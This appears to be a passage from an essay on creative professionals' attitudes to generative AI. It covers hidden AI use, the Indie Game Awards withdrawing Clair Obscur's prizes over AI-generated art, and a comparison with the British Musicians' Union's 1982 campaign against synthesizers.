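Anonymous surveys should reduce both errors, though people may not trust the anonymity. Researchers can avoid this problem with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have used AI in paid work without telling the client". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to the fifth directly. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of the second group must have counted the fifth statement.

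Conversation gives a more distorted picture of opinion than surveys do. Suppose that 70 of 100 illustrators disapprove of AI and 30 approve, but only 50 of the disapprovers and 5 of the approvers say so in public. A newcomer then hears 55 opinions, 91% of them hostile, and each of the 25 silent supporters may conclude that they are almost alone. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations like this, in which people do something privately, believe that others don't, and so keep quiet. Voss (2026) applies the term to AI at work.

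A norm against using AI can collapse quickly if it lasts only because people hide their use. If a few respected illustrators admit that they use AI, others may follow within weeks, and illustrators will seem to have changed their minds when many have only stopped hiding. Something like this may have happened among the Chinese painters in 2023, when some who had mocked AI drawings began to post their own. But hidden use can't explain most of the hostility among creative professionals. Many people who admit to using AI also object to it, and some who hide their use are probably ashamed because they share those objections.

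### The prizes withdrawn from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

The Indie Game Awards, which honour games from small independent studios, have a rule against generative AI. In December 2025 the organisers, Six One Indie, enforced it against *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by Sandfall Interactive and one of the most admired games of the year. According to The A.V. Club, screenshots from around the game's April launch showed a pillar covered in posters with generated text and images, which the studio soon removed without announcing it.

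*Clair Obscur* won Game of the Year and Debut Game at the ceremony on 18 December. The studio confirmed that day that it had used AI art in production, and two days later the organisers withdrew both prizes. GamesBeat puts the ceremony on the Saturday, hours before the withdrawal, but GamesRadar+ and The A.V. Club put it on the Thursday. Video Games Chronicle reports that the prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, and quotes the organisers' "hard stance against gen AI in video games".

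A patch removed the suspect textures five days after the game's release. According to IBTimes UK's *Indie Game Awards Strip Clair Obscur*, this made no difference to the organisers, who objected to the use of AI in making the game and not only to what was left in it. They also said that representatives of the studio had agreed, when submitting the game, that no generative AI had been used in its development. That statement, quoted in Tech Edition's *Indie Game Awards withdraws Clair Obscur honours over generative AI use*, is the organisers' account of what the studio told them. It doesn't establish whether anyone at the studio meant to mislead them, since a large team can easily lose track of who made a poster texture.

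The withdrawal therefore punished both the use of AI and an assurance that turned out to be wrong, though the organisers gave the use as their reason. Even with an honest declaration, the game would have been ineligible from the start.

A rule this strict protects the value of the human label, which matters if buyers pay more for human work. It also gives studios a reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting to a few generated posters loses them prizes they could otherwise keep unless somebody noticed, even if they have since replaced the posters. If the rule also covers chatbots used for brainstorming, it excludes a large part of the industry, since about half of GDC's respondents said in January 2026 that their companies use generative AI. Organisers who want honest declarations could ask studios to list what they used AI for and disqualify only certain uses.

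Other institutions treated the game very differently. It had already won more prizes at The Game Awards than any game before it. In February 2026, about two months after news of the withdrawal, the Academy of Interactive Arts and Sciences gave it Game of the Year and a prize for art direction, as Crecente (2026) reports in *Clair Obscur*. This doesn't mean that the academy's voters approve of generative AI, since they may have judged the rest of the art separately from a few posters.

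The case is also weak evidence about what most independent developers think. A handful of organisers made the decision under a rule they had written. Some people already resented the game's success at an award for independent games, because the game had a publisher and, as GamesRadar+ notes, a budget in the millions of dollars.

### The synthesizer comparison

People who expect opposition to AI to fade often point out that musicians once fought the synthesizer and that hardly anyone objects to it now. The best-known case began in January 1982, when the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizer players in place of the orchestra from his previous tour. On 23 May the Central London Branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments", according to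 a history quoted in MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*. The branch was especially worried about the orchestra pits of London's theatres.

Many synthesizer players belonged to the union, and some of them founded a rival, the Union of Sound Synthesists. The music press called the branch "loonies". Duxson (2022), in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today*, writes that the motion never became union policy and that the national executive passed a much more nuanced resolution in November. MusicRadar agrees that the motion was never policy but says that the executive voted for a ban. Both also say that the union lifted a ban in the late 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with the motion never having become policy.

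An interview from the time supports the milder version. In One Two Testing's *Overtones* (December 1985), the union's General Secretary, John Morton, said that complaints about "bloody synthesisers" came from players who had lost work and did not amount to a policy. His concern was staffing, and he said that if a job was worth ten people, ten people should be working on it. He considered synthesizers legitimate in pop groups, and he had never heard anyone object to a musician building a string quartet on a Fairlight, an early digital instrument. But he said an arranger who hired two violinists and a synthesizer to avoid paying a full string section could expect trouble.

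The union had reached this position through an earlier defeat. In *Players' work time*, a history of the union, Williamson and Cloonan (2016) describe how sound films wiped out much of the work of cinema orchestras from the late 1920s. The union learned that opposition alone achieved little, so it turned to controlling how employers used new technology and claiming a share of the profits for musicians. Morton was still bargaining this way in 1985. When the skater Robin Cousins planned an ice show with taped music, the union wanted an orchestra, but Morton said it would probably have settled for a newly recorded tape and a live band for part of the evening. Cousins refused, and the show didn't go ahead.

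The synthesizer's history supports part of the claim about AI. A profession can come to accept a tool that some of its members wanted to ban, and the most vocal branch may not represent the whole trade. Musicians had less reason to oppose the synthesizer where they could negotiate over staffing and pay.

But the union's acceptance does not show that its members changed their minds. In 1985 Morton was already counting synthesizer players and drum-machine operators as members, and the union admitted DJs in the 1990s. Some of the players who lost work must have left music. A trade can become friendlier to a technology because its opponents leave and newcomers who grew up with it replace them. The comparison of professional and hobbyist painters in China has the same weakness.

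The acceptance of synthesizers did not prove that the fears about them had been foolish. Union members had worried about the livelihoods of trumpet players, violinists and other players of traditional instruments, according to Q107's *How Synthesizers Cost Jobs in the Early 80s*. Even MusicRadar, which ridicules the motion, grants that technology has replaced real musicians in some parts of the business. Musicians still object to being replaced. Williamson and Cloonan mention a 2014 dispute over the National Theatre in London ending the contracts of five musicians in the play *War Horse* and using recorded music instead.

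The comparison between synthesizers and AI fails most clearly on training data. The synthesizers of 1982 produced sound with circuits, so their makers didn't need recordings by the union's members. The members were complaining about future work, and an employer could address that by hiring more players. An illustrator who objects to the training of an image generator is complaining about something a company has already done with her pictures, and her clients can't put that right by giving her more work.

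Musical instruments built from recordings are a better comparison. The union also tried to stop the use of the Mellotron, a keyboard that plays tapes of real instruments, in the 1960s. Today companies hire orchestras to record sample libraries, collections of notes that a composer can play from a computer. MusicRadar's writer attended one such session in Berlin and heard no complaints from the players about losing work to technology. They had agreed to the recording and were there as paid musicians, which is what many visual artists say the AI companies should have arranged with them. (The players with most to complain about would be those whom nobody hires any more, and they were not in the room.)

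Synthesizers also needed a musician to operate them. Manilow's tour took work from string players but gave it to keyboard players, and Morton expected drummers to become drum machine programmers. Clients, however, can use an image generator without an artist, as customers told the freelancers in Bangladesh.

British musicians also had more power to set terms than most illustrators do. Until a 1990 law effectively ended the practice, their union could make membership a condition of work in some places, and it came closest to doing so fully in orchestras. Freelance illustrators sell to many small clients and usually have no union that can withhold their work. How musicians adapted to the synthesizer depended partly on bargaining that most illustrators cannot do.
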